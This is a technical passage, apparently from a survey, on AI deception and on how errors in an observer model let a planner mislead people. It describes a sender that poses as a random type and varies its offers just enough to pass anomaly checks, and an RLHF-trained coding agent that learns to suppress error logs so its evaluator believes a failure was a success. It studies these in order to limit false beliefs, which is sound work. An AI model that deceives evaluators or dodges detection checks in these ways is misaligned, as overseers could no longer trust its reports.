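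The study clearly shows that the assumed observer model was wrong about people, but it is weaker evidence that suspicion was the reason. Liu and colleagues had no group without the warning, and the path to the right destination is harder for a person to compute than for an algorithm. Their score may also exaggerate the effect because it takes the highest of several wrong destinations. A participant who puts all her weight on one destination at random scores +0.33 on average with three destinations and +0.6 with five. Since accuracy at the first stopping point was near chance, guessing could account for some of what looks like distrust. The participants also had little to lose by being wrong, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

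By contrast, people usually read honest movement correctly in the user studies by Savas and colleagues. In the first study, 320 people each saw part of one path on a small grid with two destinations, guessed where the vehicle was going and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The 16 conditions, with 20 people in each, combined four ways of choosing the path with four stopping points between 25% and 90% of the way along it. The shortest path served as the honest baseline. The planner that used a model of the observer's predictions led people to the wrong destination ten times as often as the shortest path did, and twice as often as an older method that improves a path through small local changes.

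Savas and colleagues don't mention warning participants about tricks, which fits the idea that suspicion explains why the other study's results differed. But they also used smaller maps and fewer destinations, and each participant judged one path instead of 38. An experiment that warned a random half of its participants and kept everything else the same would separate these explanations.

The second study by Savas and colleagues, with 240 people and four destinations, shows that an honest path can mislead people who suspect nothing. One simple way to deceive is to visit a decoy before going to the real goal. On this map, the decoy lay on the shortest path to the goal, so this method produced exactly that path. Some people guessed wrong after seeing it, though many of them named the true destination as their second choice. The planner that used a model of the observer misled people more than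 this method did on all three measures. Savas and colleagues leave to future work how much errors in that model would matter.

### Reasoning at different depths

The planners in the hoist and robot examples both misjudge how deeply the observer reasons. The hoist planner assumes that the worker thinks about why someone might inflate a figure, but she does not. The robot's planner assumes that the onlooker does not think about feints, but she does.

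An observer also cannot correct her model by updating her beliefs when the agent she observes reasons more deeply than she does. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) explains that to model a deeper reasoner, the observer would have to represent her own reasoning from the outside, which leads to paradoxes of self-reference. She therefore explains the deeper agent's behaviour as that of some shallower agent she can represent.

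The 2026 journal version, *ℵ-IPOMDP*, demonstrates this in a repeated ultimatum game between simulated players. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share in steps of a tenth. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The receiver knows of three types of sender. One makes random offers, and the other two try to keep as much as they can, with minimum profits of 0.1 and 0.5. The receiver should reject low offers from the two profit-seeking types until the sender improves them, but accept every offer from the random type, because rejecting those achieves nothing.

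A sender that reasons more deeply than the receiver can predict the receiver's inferences and pose as a random sender. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the receiver thinks a profit-seeking sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. Because a random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers with the same probability, the receiver attributes a run of low offers to bad luck. On average, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on the sender's minimum profit.

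The receiver's model is misspecified because the true sender is not among its three types, and updating by Bayes' rule only moves probability among those types. This sender misleads on purpose, but one that opened high and then lowered its offers for an innocent reason would leave the receiver with the same false belief.

A second game is zero-sum, so one player wins what the other loses. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, and one player may know which. The uninformed player tries to infer the table from the other's moves. An informed player that reasons more deeply than its opponent makes its first move as if the wrong table were in use. The uninformed player then picks the column that would lose it nothing in that table but loses it 4 points in the real one. The average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points. An uninformed player that reasoned one layer deeper than the informed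 player recognized the bluff and won 2 points per round by exploiting it.

#### Noticing that the model has failed

The receiver cannot work out what a sender that reasons more deeply than it does is doing, but it can notice that no sender it knows of would behave this way. As a remedy, *ℵ-IPOMDP* gives the receiver two checks to run against every type in its model after each round.

- For the first check, it simulates 200 sequences of offers from the type and compresses each with gzip, a standard compression program. The real sequence passes if it compresses about as well as the simulated ones do. A suspiciously regular series of offers compresses too well.
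- For the second, it compares its total earnings with the range it would expect against that type.

Once every type has failed a check, the receiver stops relying on its model and rejects all further offers. This also costs the receiver money, but it is meant as a deterrent, because a sender that reasons more deeply can predict the rejection and will want to avoid it.

In the reported simulations, the checks reduced the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The receiver earned about 0.1 per round without the checks, and the best settings doubled this against the sender with the low minimum profit. Against the sender with the high minimum, the checks usually ended the game early, and the receiver earned more than 0.1 only with the loosest settings of both checks. The checks limited the deception but did not end it, because the sender varied its offers just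 enough to keep passing.

They also made the receiver suspicious of honest signals, as described above. When the sender was random, the receiver wrongly cut it off in almost every game at the tightest settings and in somewhat fewer than half at the loosest. Even at the loosest settings, the receiver's average reward was about 0.4 instead of the expected 0.5. *ℵ-IPOMDP* acknowledges that model error can cause a mismatch, as manipulation can, and compares the overreaction to paranoia. An observer who uses such a check is harder for an honest planner to predict, since she may reject a true message only because it is unusual.

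A planner could run the same kind of check on its observers. If it expects a worker to discount the 125 kg figure and she hangs 120 kg from the hoist, her behavior fits no observer in its model. The planner should then stop adjusting its figures and give her the unadjusted one. This helps the next worker more than the present one, because the planner gets the evidence only after she has acted on the false belief.

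### Whether deception needs intent

Whether the hoist planner deceived the worker depends on the definition. In ordinary usage, deception requires an intent to mislead, and there are practical reasons to keep that requirement. People can misread any message, so if effects alone counted, the robot that went straight to its destination would have deceived the suspicious onlooker. The remedy also depends on intent. The planner that tried to inform the worker needs a better model of her, but a planner whose goal is to make her overload the hoist needs a different goal, because a better model would only make it more dangerous.

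*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* formally defines an agent S as deceiving an agent T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the statement, and S does not believe the statement. S intends an outcome if that outcome was sufficient reason for its choice, meaning that S would be willing to choose differently if the outcome were going to happen anyway. One can test this from behaviour alone.

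In the hoist case, the planner reported a limit of 125 kg so that the worker would load no more than 100 kg. When she loads 120 kg, the planner did not intend her decision, so this is not deception. But if she has only 90 kg to lift and uses the hoist because of the report, all three conditions for deception hold: the planner intended a safe load, she falsely believes that the limit is 125 kg, and the planner does not believe it. The harmless case therefore counts as deception and the dangerous one does not. This happens because the first condition concerns her decision, not her belief. Under the paper's informal wording, which describes deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief, neither case is deception.

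*ℵ-IPOMDP* sets four conditions for deception. The deceiver's policy must give it at least as much reward as any other policy, the deceiver must cause a belief it knows to be false, the victim must act worse as a result, and the deceiver must reason more deeply than the victim. The worker who loads 120 kg does act worse, but the planner did not knowingly give her a false belief, so its behavior again does not count as deception.

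*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, takes from studies of animal signalling a functional definition of deception that does not depend on intent. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the signaller's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and by doing so benefits the signaller or could benefit it. The worker who believes 125 and loads 120 meets the first two conditions. Whether the third is met depends on how the designer set up the reward. A planner that is rewarded every time a worker uses the hoist gains from her mistake, so it has deceived her. A planner that is rewarded only for accurate beliefs gains nothing, so it has not deceived her, although she is in the same danger.

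The survey distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a system produces nonsense or content unfaithful to its source and does not benefit from anyone's reaction. The hoist planner fits neither category well because it has the true limit and deliberately states a different figure.

Other definitions also drop the condition about gain. The regret definition described earlier compares the listener with how she would have done without the conversation, so whether the report deceived the worker depends on what she believed beforehand. It deceived her if she had guessed 110 kg, because it took her further from the truth, but not if she had guessed 200 kg, because it brought her closer. The false-belief limit does not depend on motive or gain, so a designer who wants to prevent overcorrection as well as lying has reason to prefer such a rule. Its weakness is that the planner applies it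 with the same observer model that caused the mistake.

A view between these positions is that the planner can be reckless. In the legal sense, a person is reckless when they know of a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. Let $p$ be the planner's own probability that the worker takes figures at face value, and assume that otherwise she takes off a fifth. If the planner reports 125 kg, the expected error in her belief is $25p$ kg. If it reports the true 100 kg, the expected error is $20(1-p)$ kg. Reporting 125 kg gives the smaller expected error whenever $p$ is below $20/45$, or about 0.44. A planner with $p=0.4$ therefore reports 125 kg, although by its own estimate there is a 40% chance that she will believe a dangerous falsehood. That planner did not mean to mislead her, but its report is hard to call an honest mistake, particularly if it could have shown her the plate. If the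 objective counts an overestimate as ten times worse than an underestimate of the same size, the planner inflates the figure only when $p$ is below about 0.07.

This view sorts the cases better than the other two. Under it, the planner that gambles with the hoist is at fault, and the robot that walks straight to room A is not, since every other route would be no clearer to the onlooker. But the view depends on the planner knowing that its model is poor. A planner that has grown confident in a misspecified model may put $p$ near zero, in which case it is not reckless. Any blame would then fall on the people who deployed the planner without checking its predictions against what workers believed.

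## How accurate the observer model has to be

No model of a person is exact, so a planner's predictions of what people believe will contain some errors. How much error is acceptable depends mainly on how many messages the planner sends and whether the errors are in the same direction.

### How errors add up over a conversation

Bayes' rule turns into addition if one writes beliefs as log-odds. The log-odds of a belief $b$ are $\ln\frac{b}{1-b}$, which is 0 for a belief of 0.50, about 2.2 for 0.90 and about −2.2 for 0.10. Each message $m_i$ adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so after $n$ messages

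$$\ln\frac{b_n}{1-b_n}=\ln\frac{b_0}{1-b_0}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(m_i\mid\varphi)}{P(m_i\mid\neg\varphi)}$$

Here $b_0$ is the observer's prior belief in the statement $\varphi$, and the probabilities are those she would assign to each message given the earlier messages. The observer model computes the same sum with its own ratios, so its errors add up too.

Suppose a coding assistant sends an observer clean logs from 20 test runs of a broken program. Its model of her uses $q=0.9$, the value at which a clean log doesn't change her belief, so it predicts she will keep giving the program a 0.50 chance of working. Her real $q$ is 0.74, so each log raises her log-odds by $\ln(0.9/0.74)$, or about 0.2. After 20 logs, her log-odds have risen by about 4, and she gives the program a 0.98 chance of working.

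No single log raises her actual belief by more than 0.05. Measuring the rise in belief from the start of the conversation stops a planner with an accurate model from deceiving her in small steps, but it doesn't help here because the model predicts no rise at all.

An error in the assumed prior matters less because it is added to the sum only once. If the prior log-odds are off by 0.2, this error still shifts the total by only 0.2 after 20 messages.

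Errors partly cancel if they are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. With a standard deviation of 0.2 per message, the total error after 20 messages has a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{20}$, about 0.89. When the model predicts 0.50, the real belief typically lies between 0.29 and 0.71. That is much better than 0.98, but the belief still exceeds 0.55 about 41% of the time. In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because one wrong value of $q$ pushes every prediction in the same direction.

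A planner can have the right $q$ and still misjudge how the observer combines messages. Suppose it sends the same clean log 20 times to an observer with $q=0.8$. If she recognises the copies, only the first counts and her belief is 0.53. If she treats each copy as new evidence, her belief is 0.91.

Her ratios may also change as she sees more observations. Lang and colleagues describe an idealised evaluator who updates her beliefs, including her opinion of the agent's policy, with each new observation. If a few clean logs persuade her that the assistant doesn't hide errors, her $q$ falls and each later clean log shifts her beliefs more.

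When the model predicts a belief of 0.50, its total error in log-odds must stay below 0.2 to ensure that the observer's actual belief is not above 0.55. If 20 errors of equal size all point the same way, each must be below 0.01, so every likelihood ratio must be right to within about 1%.

### Learning what people want with a wrong model

For the related problem of learning what someone wants by watching what she does, there are theorems about how much error a model of a person may contain. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study a system that assumes a model of how people act given their goals and picks the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the observed actions most likely. They ask how far the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ can be from the true ones $\theta^*$ when the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ differs slightly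 from the person's real policy $\pi^*$.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between the policies. It is the average, over the actions the person really takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the action's real probability to its probability under the model. It is zero only if the two policies agree.

Their instability theorem applies to any problem with continuous actions, such as steering. Given any model, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, one can construct a person whose policy stays within $\varepsilon$ of the model in every state and for every possible reward, and whose single most likely actions are the recorded ones, but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. (The printed theorem puts the squared error above half the largest squared distance between any two parameter values. The construction guarantees only about a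 quarter, because the estimate may fall in the middle of the range.)

In the example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ sets which end of the range gives more reward. The system records one action, 1, and infers that $\theta$ is about 1. But the person's $\theta$ is near 0, and people with $\theta$ near 0 overvalue actions in a small interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, such a person hardly ever acts inside it, so a model that omits this bias still describes her almost perfectly. The system infers the wrong $\theta$ because the one recorded action happens to fall in that interval.

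Hong and colleagues regard this person as contrived, and their stability theorem rules her out. It requires both policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. To see what this means, fix a state and an action, and plot the logarithm of the action's probability against $\theta$. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. An action that becomes less attractive as $\theta$ rises can then never become more attractive again as $\theta$ rises further. Under this condition,

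$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

The left side averages over the data sets the person might produce, and the right side averages over the states she actually visits.

With unlimited data, the bound follows from the curvature condition, which implies that the inferred parameters fit her behaviour better than the true ones do, by at least $\frac{c}{2}$ times the squared distance between them. But nothing fits her behaviour better than her own policy, and the model with the true parameters fits worse than her policy by exactly the divergence, so the squared distance is at most $\frac{2}{c}$ times the divergence. This argument uses only the model's curvature, which a designer can check. It also implies that, if the model has the required curvature,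 a large error in the instability theorem can come only from unrepresentative data.

The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so making the inferred parameters ten times more accurate may take an observer model with a hundred times less divergence.

The condition can fail for ordinary behaviour. Hong and colleagues give a 3×3 grid in which moving up is the best choice when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They warn that someone who relies on the bound where the condition fails could unknowingly make catastrophically bad inferences.

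They also bound the divergence for two specific biases: wrong beliefs about how the world responds to one's actions, and too strong a preference for early rewards. These bounds are very loose, so the experiments are more informative. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their grid experiments, the first bound allows a divergence of up to 75,000 times the error in the person's beliefs about the world.

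In the grid experiments, a simulated person moved towards a goal past lava, with a 30% chance of slipping in a direction she had not chosen. She could also stop at a nearer square with a smaller reward. The system had to infer how much the goal was worth to her, assuming that she was noisily optimal (she chose better actions with higher probability). In fact, she underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too much about early rewards. Across three grids, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the assumed model and her actual behaviour.

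The same was true in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The system had to infer the pad's position from how simulated players steered when they misjudged the engine's power or were still learning.

Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing a simplified version and trained a network to imitate them. The players underestimated gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As its model of the players, the researchers gave the system a mixture of a near-optimal policy and the imitated human policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the share of the human policy rose, and no small modelling error led to a very bad inference.

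This evidence is encouraging but narrow. Each task had one unknown number, the "real human" was a network trained on pooled data, and the models improved along a straight line towards it. No one searched for the actions on which the model was worst.

### What a correct belief model leaves open

Lang and colleagues ask what a system can learn about an evaluator's goals if it knows exactly how she forms beliefs from a log. As before, she compares runs by how good they look to her, which is $\mathbf B G$ in matrix form. If some change $G'$ to the returns satisfies $\mathbf B G'=0$, then $G$ and $G+G'$ lead her to make the same choices, so the system can't distinguish them however much feedback she gives. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the set of all such changes that some reward function could produce.

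In the CUDA example, the log after a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, adding 100 to the value of success with suppressed error messages and subtracting 100 from the value of success with ordinary logging changes none of her judgements. An agent trained on the altered values learns to suppress error messages, even though the system's model of her beliefs is perfect.

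The NumPy example has no ambiguity. We can determine the value of not trying from the logs that the evaluator can read without doubt. We can then use her opinion of the silent log to work out the value of a quiet success.

Lang and colleagues trained agents in both examples, with and without the correct belief model:

| Case | Standard RLHF teaches the agent to | With the correct belief model it learns to | Best policy restored? |
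|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, $p_{\text{hide}}=0.5$ | install with errors suppressed | install with errors suppressed | No |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, $p_{\text{hide}}=0.9$ | install with ordinary logging | stop after the drivers | Yes |
| NumPy, evaluator 90% sure that silence means success | skip NumPy | install with ordinary logging | Yes |
| NumPy, evaluator 10% sure that silence means success | install with a long log | install with ordinary logging | Yes |

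The method's success in three of four cases overstates its reliability. The ambiguity explains the failure in the first case, but it is also present in the second, where Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. Only the two NumPy results follow from the theory. In another of their examples, some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the evaluator's limited view.

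Where the ambiguity vanishes, they prove that small errors in the belief matrix cause small errors in the inferred returns. If the assumed matrix is $\mathbf B+\Delta$, with $\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\rho$ and $\rho$ small enough, then

$$\lVert\tilde G-G\rVert\le\rho\,\lVert G\rVert\,Q$$

where $Q$ depends only on $\mathbf B$ and on which returns are possible. The estimated value of any policy is off by no more than the same amount.

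How small the modelling error must be depends on how close the situation is to being ambiguous. Let $\kappa$ be the smallest change in how the runs look to the evaluator that a change of size 1 in the returns can produce. The situation is ambiguous when $\kappa=0$. A direct calculation, not taken from the paper, gives a simpler bound than $Q$. The error in the inferred returns, $\tilde G-G$, is the result of applying the least-squares fit to $-\Delta G$, so its size is at most $\frac{\rho}{\kappa-\rho}\lVert G\rVert$ when $\rho<\kappa$. With $\rho=0.05$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the inferred returns are off by at most about 11%. With $\kappa=0.1$, the same modelling error could produce an error as large as the returns.

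### Which errors do most harm

Some errors in the observer model are far worse than others that look the same size. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and measured how much probability a system gave to their true rewards. When the system treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior.

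Modelling the right type of bias with the wrong strength was often much better than ignoring the bias. So was modelling the wrong kind of short-sightedness, for example assuming that a person discounted later rewards more steeply when she actually looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. A correctly modelled biased person could even reveal more about her goals than a perfectly rational one, because her behaviour varied more with what she wanted. Most of these simulations used random problems with ten states, though a simulated driving task gave similar results.

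A system can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive packet of peanuts, because of its flashy wrapping, and buys it. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

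Freedman and colleagues simulated several versions of this mistake in grids with lava. When one list of options contained the other and both included the best option, gains and losses balanced out on average, because swapping any two lists that caused a loss gave an equally likely pair that produced an equal gain. The worst results came when the lists only partly overlapped and the person had never considered the best option. Losses in those cases could be ten times the largest in the neighbouring cases. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, so a designer who tested a few typical cases would probably have seen nothing wrong.

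### From inferred rewards to a limit on false beliefs

These theorems are about learning what people want. A planner that must limit false beliefs has to predict what people will believe. That is a different calculation, so each theorem needs a separate argument before it applies to such a planner.

Learning rewards from behaviour can magnify a small model error when $\kappa$ is small, because it works backwards from behaviour to its cause. Predicting a belief works forwards from the message, and the error is easier to bound. Belief changes by at most a quarter of the change in log-odds, so if the model has the right prior and its log likelihood ratio for each message is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, its predicted belief after $n$ messages is off by at most $n\varepsilon/4$. This bound is linear, like the one in the stability theorem, but doesn't require log-concavity. A planner could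 use it as a safety margin by subtracting it from $\delta$, the limit on how much the belief may rise. With $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 10 messages, the planner would allow a predicted rise of only 0.025. With 20 messages, the margin would use up the whole limit.

But $\varepsilon$ has to hold for every message the planner might send, whereas a model fitted to data is accurate on average over messages people have already seen. A model that is off by 4 on one message in 10,000 and exact on the rest has an average error of 0.0004. If the planner finds that message, it can move the observer's belief from 0.50 to 0.98 in a single step while the model predicts no change.

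A planner that searches for rewarding messages can also find ones that trigger an ordinary person's quirks, so the reassurance that Hong and colleagues offer does not hold here. Their example relies on a person contrived to have quirks in exactly the situations the data covers.

The ambiguity result applies only in part to a limit on false beliefs. Such a limit doesn't depend on the observer's preferences, so a planner that knows her beliefs and what really happened could refuse to hide a failed installation even if the learned reward favoured hiding it. The ambiguity returns if the planner has to infer her beliefs from her choices, because it can't distinguish beliefs that lead to the same choices.

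Restoring the best policy can still leave the evaluator with false beliefs. In the second CUDA case, the agent correctly stops after installing the drivers, but the evaluator is then 90% sure that it hid a failure that never happened. If she was less than 85% sure before she read the log, the best policy breaks a limit of 0.05 on the increase in her false belief. A planner bound by that limit would have to explain to her why the log shows nothing after the drivers, or do something else.

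Of the findings about kinds of error, the one about unseen options probably matters most for an observer model, because the equivalent mistake there is being wrong about what the observer sees. Suppose an error message is on page 30 of a log, and an observer with $q=0.1$ reads only the first page, which is clean. The model assumes that she reads everything and predicts that her belief in the program falls from 0.50 to 0.10, but it rises to 0.90. The model's log-odds are off by 4.4 after one message, as much as after 22 messages with an error of 0.2 each. A designer with time to improve only one part of the observer model should probably find out what people read before refining estimates of how they interpret it.

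## Taking the worst case over a set of observer models

Designers who cannot tell whether an observer's $q$ is 0.1 or 0.8 do not have to bet on one value. They can list every observer they consider possible and let the planner send a message only if it keeps within the false-belief limit for all of them. The list is the model set, written $\mathcal M$, and the rule is a worst-case constraint:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{M\in\mathcal M}\big[b_M(\varphi\mid a_t)-b_M(\varphi)\big]\le\delta\;\text{ for every false }\varphi$$

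The planner still estimates its reward with its best single guess about the observer. Only the limit has to hold for the whole set.

### Two model sets for the clean log

In the broken program example, the prior is 0.5 and $\delta=0.05$. If the set contains every $q$ from 0.1 to 0.8, the largest predicted rise is 0.40, at $q=0.1$, so the planner cannot send the clean log. It can send the log that shows the errors, which lowers the observer's belief for every $q$ in the set.

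If the set covers values of $q$ from 0.75 to 0.9, the largest predicted rise is 0.045 and the planner may send the clean log. An observer with $q=0.1$ is then no better off than with a single wrong model. Her belief rises by 0.40, but the planner's records show that it respected the limit.

An unknown prior can go into the set as well. If a message is $r$ times as likely when $\varphi$ is true as when it is false, the largest rise it can cause for any prior is

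$$\frac{\sqrt r-1}{\sqrt r+1}$$

For $q=0.75$, $r$ is 1.2 and the largest rise in belief is 0.046, so the clean log still passes whatever the observer believed beforehand. For $q=0.1$, $r$ is 9 and the largest rise is 0.50. This rise occurs when the observer starts with a belief of 0.25, so an observer who initially doubts the program is most at risk from the clean log.

A set of models also makes it harder for a planner to find a misleading message that passes by luck. In the earlier calculation, a misleading action passed one noisy model with a probability of 0.6%, and a search through 1,000 such actions nearly always found one that passed. If each action must pass three models with independent errors, the chance of finding one in 1,000 falls to about 0.02%, but the planner would also ban a harmless action 67% of the time, up from 31%. But three models that one team fits to the same data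 will share many of their errors, and a search will find the messages on which all three are wrong.

### Planning against the worst observer

A method for planning with such a set already exists, but for agents that want to deceive. The robbers of Ornik and Topcu may not know the rule by which the police revise their suspicions, only that it belongs to a set $\mathcal F$. They look for the policy that earns the most against the least favourable rules:

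$$\max_{\pi}\;\inf_{f_0,\dots,f_{T-1}\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}L(s_t,B_t,\pi_t)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the reward that depends on the police's belief $B_t$, and $f_t$ is the rule the police use at time $t$. The robbers can solve this with robust dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. For each position and police belief at that step, they find the rule in $\mathcal F$ that would hurt them most after each action, then choose the action whose worst result is best. They use those results as the value of reaching the last step and repeat the calculation for the step before.

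In a simulation, the police reconsidered their suspicion at each step with probability 0.1, but the robbers knew only that the probability lay between 0.05 and 0.2. Their worst-case plan earned about 3.5 per step, compared with 3.9 for a plan made with full knowledge. Ornik and Topcu explain that the loss was small because, whatever the probability, the robbers do best to stay at the bank until the police catch on, feign interest in another bank, and come back. A planner with a log to send doesn't have this advantage, because it should send the clean log at one end of the set of observer models and withhold it at the other.

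For an honest planner using this method, the worst case is the observer who is easiest to fool, whereas for a deceiver it is the one who is hardest to fool. If $q$ is between 0.1 and 0.8, the honest planner has to prepare for 0.1 and the deceiver for 0.8.

Subtracting a penalty for false beliefs from the reward, with the algorithm unchanged, makes a credulous observer the least favourable one only if the penalty outweighs the reward the planner gains from being trusted. Otherwise, the least favourable observer is again the sceptic. The worst-case constraint avoids this problem by keeping the limit on false beliefs separate from the reward.

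For the limit, the planner can keep a running upper bound $u_t$ on the log-odds that the observer gives to the false statement. It starts at her prior log-odds and adds the largest increase that any model in the set predicts for each message:

$$u_{t+1}=u_t+\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\ln\frac{P_M(m_t\mid\varphi)}{P_M(m_t\mid\neg\varphi)}$$

The planner may send $m_t$ only if the belief that corresponds to $u_{t+1}$ is at most $\delta$ above her prior. It doesn't need to see what she currently believes. (Ornik and Topcu consider one kind of ignorance at a time, so the robbers who are unsure of the rule can still see which bank the police believe to be the target.)

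#### Whether the observer may change between messages

The running bound allows a different observer model for every message. The alternative is to assume that one unknown model holds for the whole conversation. This choice can determine which messages the planner may send.

Suppose a broken program fails only on some runs, and the planner wants to show the observer a log with errors followed by a clean log from a later run. The set again contains every $q$ from 0.1 to 0.8, and the rise in belief is measured from the start of the conversation. If the same $q$ applies to both logs, the observer's odds that the program works end at $0.09/(q(1-q))$. This is never above 1 in this range, so no observer's belief ends above 0.50 and the planner may show both logs. If $q$ can change between the logs, the worst-case observer barely reacts to the errors ($q=0.8$) and then trusts the clean log ($q=0.1$).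 Her belief ends at 0.82, so the planner must withhold the clean log.

If an observer always reads the same way, this wrongly rules out showing her all the evidence. But the skimming observer from earlier, who trusts a clean one-page log and learns little from a clean forty-page one, reads with $q=0.1$ at one moment and $q=0.8$ at the next. No model with a fixed $q$ describes her, while a set whose models may change at each step includes her.

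Changing models are also easier to compute with, because the planner needs to track only the running bound. With a fixed model, it has to track the observer's belief under every candidate, because a candidate that looks harmless after the first message may be the worst one after the second. With 100 levels of belief and five candidates, that can mean ten billion combinations, compared with 100 for the bound. Ornik and Topcu choose changing models because they are generally easier to solve, and because they also cover police whose rule depends on everything that has happened so far, provided the rule stays within the set.

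### Persuaders who do not know their listener

Economists study the same lack of knowledge about the observer from the persuader's side. In Bayesian persuasion, a model that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, a sender commits, before learning the facts, to a rule for what to reveal. The receiver knows this rule, updates their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and then acts.

The standard solution depends heavily on knowing the receiver. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) illustrates this with a seller of apples. The buyer thinks an apple is good with probability 1/3. She gains 1 from buying a good apple and loses 1 from buying a bad one. The seller promises to call every good apple "probably good" and to say the same of 49.9% of the bad ones. When the buyer hears "probably good", she is just over 50% sure that the apple is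 good, so she buys it. This happens about two-thirds of the time. If her prior were 0.32 instead of 1/3, the same message would leave her less than 50% sure, and she would never buy.

A planner under a false-belief limit has the same weakness if its most rewarding message uses up the whole limit. Yang and Zhang have the seller plan for the worst of the buyer's nearly best responses. No fast algorithm can solve this exactly in general unless P = NP, but they give fast algorithms for problems with few possible facts or few possible actions.

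*Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) lets the receiver learn from sources the sender does not control. In its example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, guilty of a misdemeanour with probability 1/4 and guilty of a felony with probability 1/4. The judge convicts if she is at least 2/3 sure of guilt, and she gives a longer sentence the more likely she thinks it is that the crime was a felony. If she has no other information, the prosecutor's best plan is to call every guilty defendant "guilty" and half of the innocent ones too, which leaves her exactly 2/3 sure. But a hostile witness who knows the truth could occasionally confirm a felony. Whenever the witness confirmed nothing, the judge's confidence would fall just below 2/3 and she would acquit, so this plan guarantees the prosecutor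 nothing.

The prosecutor gets the best guarantee by revealing everything. Admitting when a defendant is innocent and calling everyone else "guilty" without naming the crime gives the same guarantee, and also brings longer sentences if no witness appears. Dworczak and Pavan therefore have the sender keep only the policies with the best guarantee, then choose the one that does best under the sender's best guess. The worst-case constraint is similar in that the planner uses its best guess to choose among the messages that the set of observer models allows.

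The set of observer models can come from data. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, considers a prosecutor who knows only that the judge convicts 40% of defendants, and that she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Her average belief in guilt is lowest if she was 50% sure about everyone she convicted and certain that the others were innocent, which gives $0.4\times0.5=20\%$. It is highest if she was certain about everyone she convicted and 50% sure about the rest, which gives $0.4+0.6\times0.5=70\%$. The prosecutor should plan for 20%, and can then guarantee a conviction rate of 40% by recommending conviction for all the guilty and a quarter of the innocent.

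This works because 20% is the worst prior whatever the prosecutor does. Rosenthal proves that with two possible actions and more than two states of the world, no single prior is the worst for every policy, and no policy is guaranteed to do as well as the one that produced the data.

### Protecting the observer instead of the sender

All of these guarantees protect the sender's payoff, and a policy can be robust in that sense while leaving the receiver badly misled. Kosterina, in *Persuasion with Unknown Beliefs*, has a drug company design an experiment to win over a regulator whose prior it does not know. The company knows only that the regulator gives probability at least $\beta$ to the drug's safety being $\alpha$ or higher, and that the regulator approves if the expected safety is at least $a^*$, which is below $\alpha$. For a drug with true safety $\omega$ below $a^*$, the experiment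 with the best guarantee wins approval with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{\beta(\alpha-a^*)}{(1-\beta)(a^*-\omega)},\,1\right\}$$

With $\beta=0.5$, $\alpha=0.7$ and $a^*=0.6$, a drug with a safety of 0.1 gets approved one time in five. If the company knew the regulator's prior, the least safe drugs would never be approved. Because the company guards against the worst-case regulator, it spreads its false recommendations over all bad drugs, including the most dangerous.

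A persuader's guarantee is also an average over the facts that might turn out to be true, so what the persuader gains from a falsehood in one case can offset what it loses by being candid in another. The false-belief limit instead applies to the program that is actually broken.

Rosenthal's method would help a planner less than it helps the prosecutor. Data on which programs a manager approved could narrow down the manager's prior but would do little to narrow down $q$, which matters more over a long conversation. This problem doesn't arise in the persuasion models, where the receiver knows the sender's rule, so there is no doubt about how she reads a message.

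### Why the set must leave some readers out

A wider set of observer models may protect more people, but if the set contained every possible reader, no planner could do anything.

Let $m$ be any message, $\varphi$ a false statement and $b$ the observer's prior belief in it, strictly between 0 and 1. Her odds after the message are her prior odds times

$$r=\frac{P(m\mid\varphi)}{P(m\mid\neg\varphi)}$$

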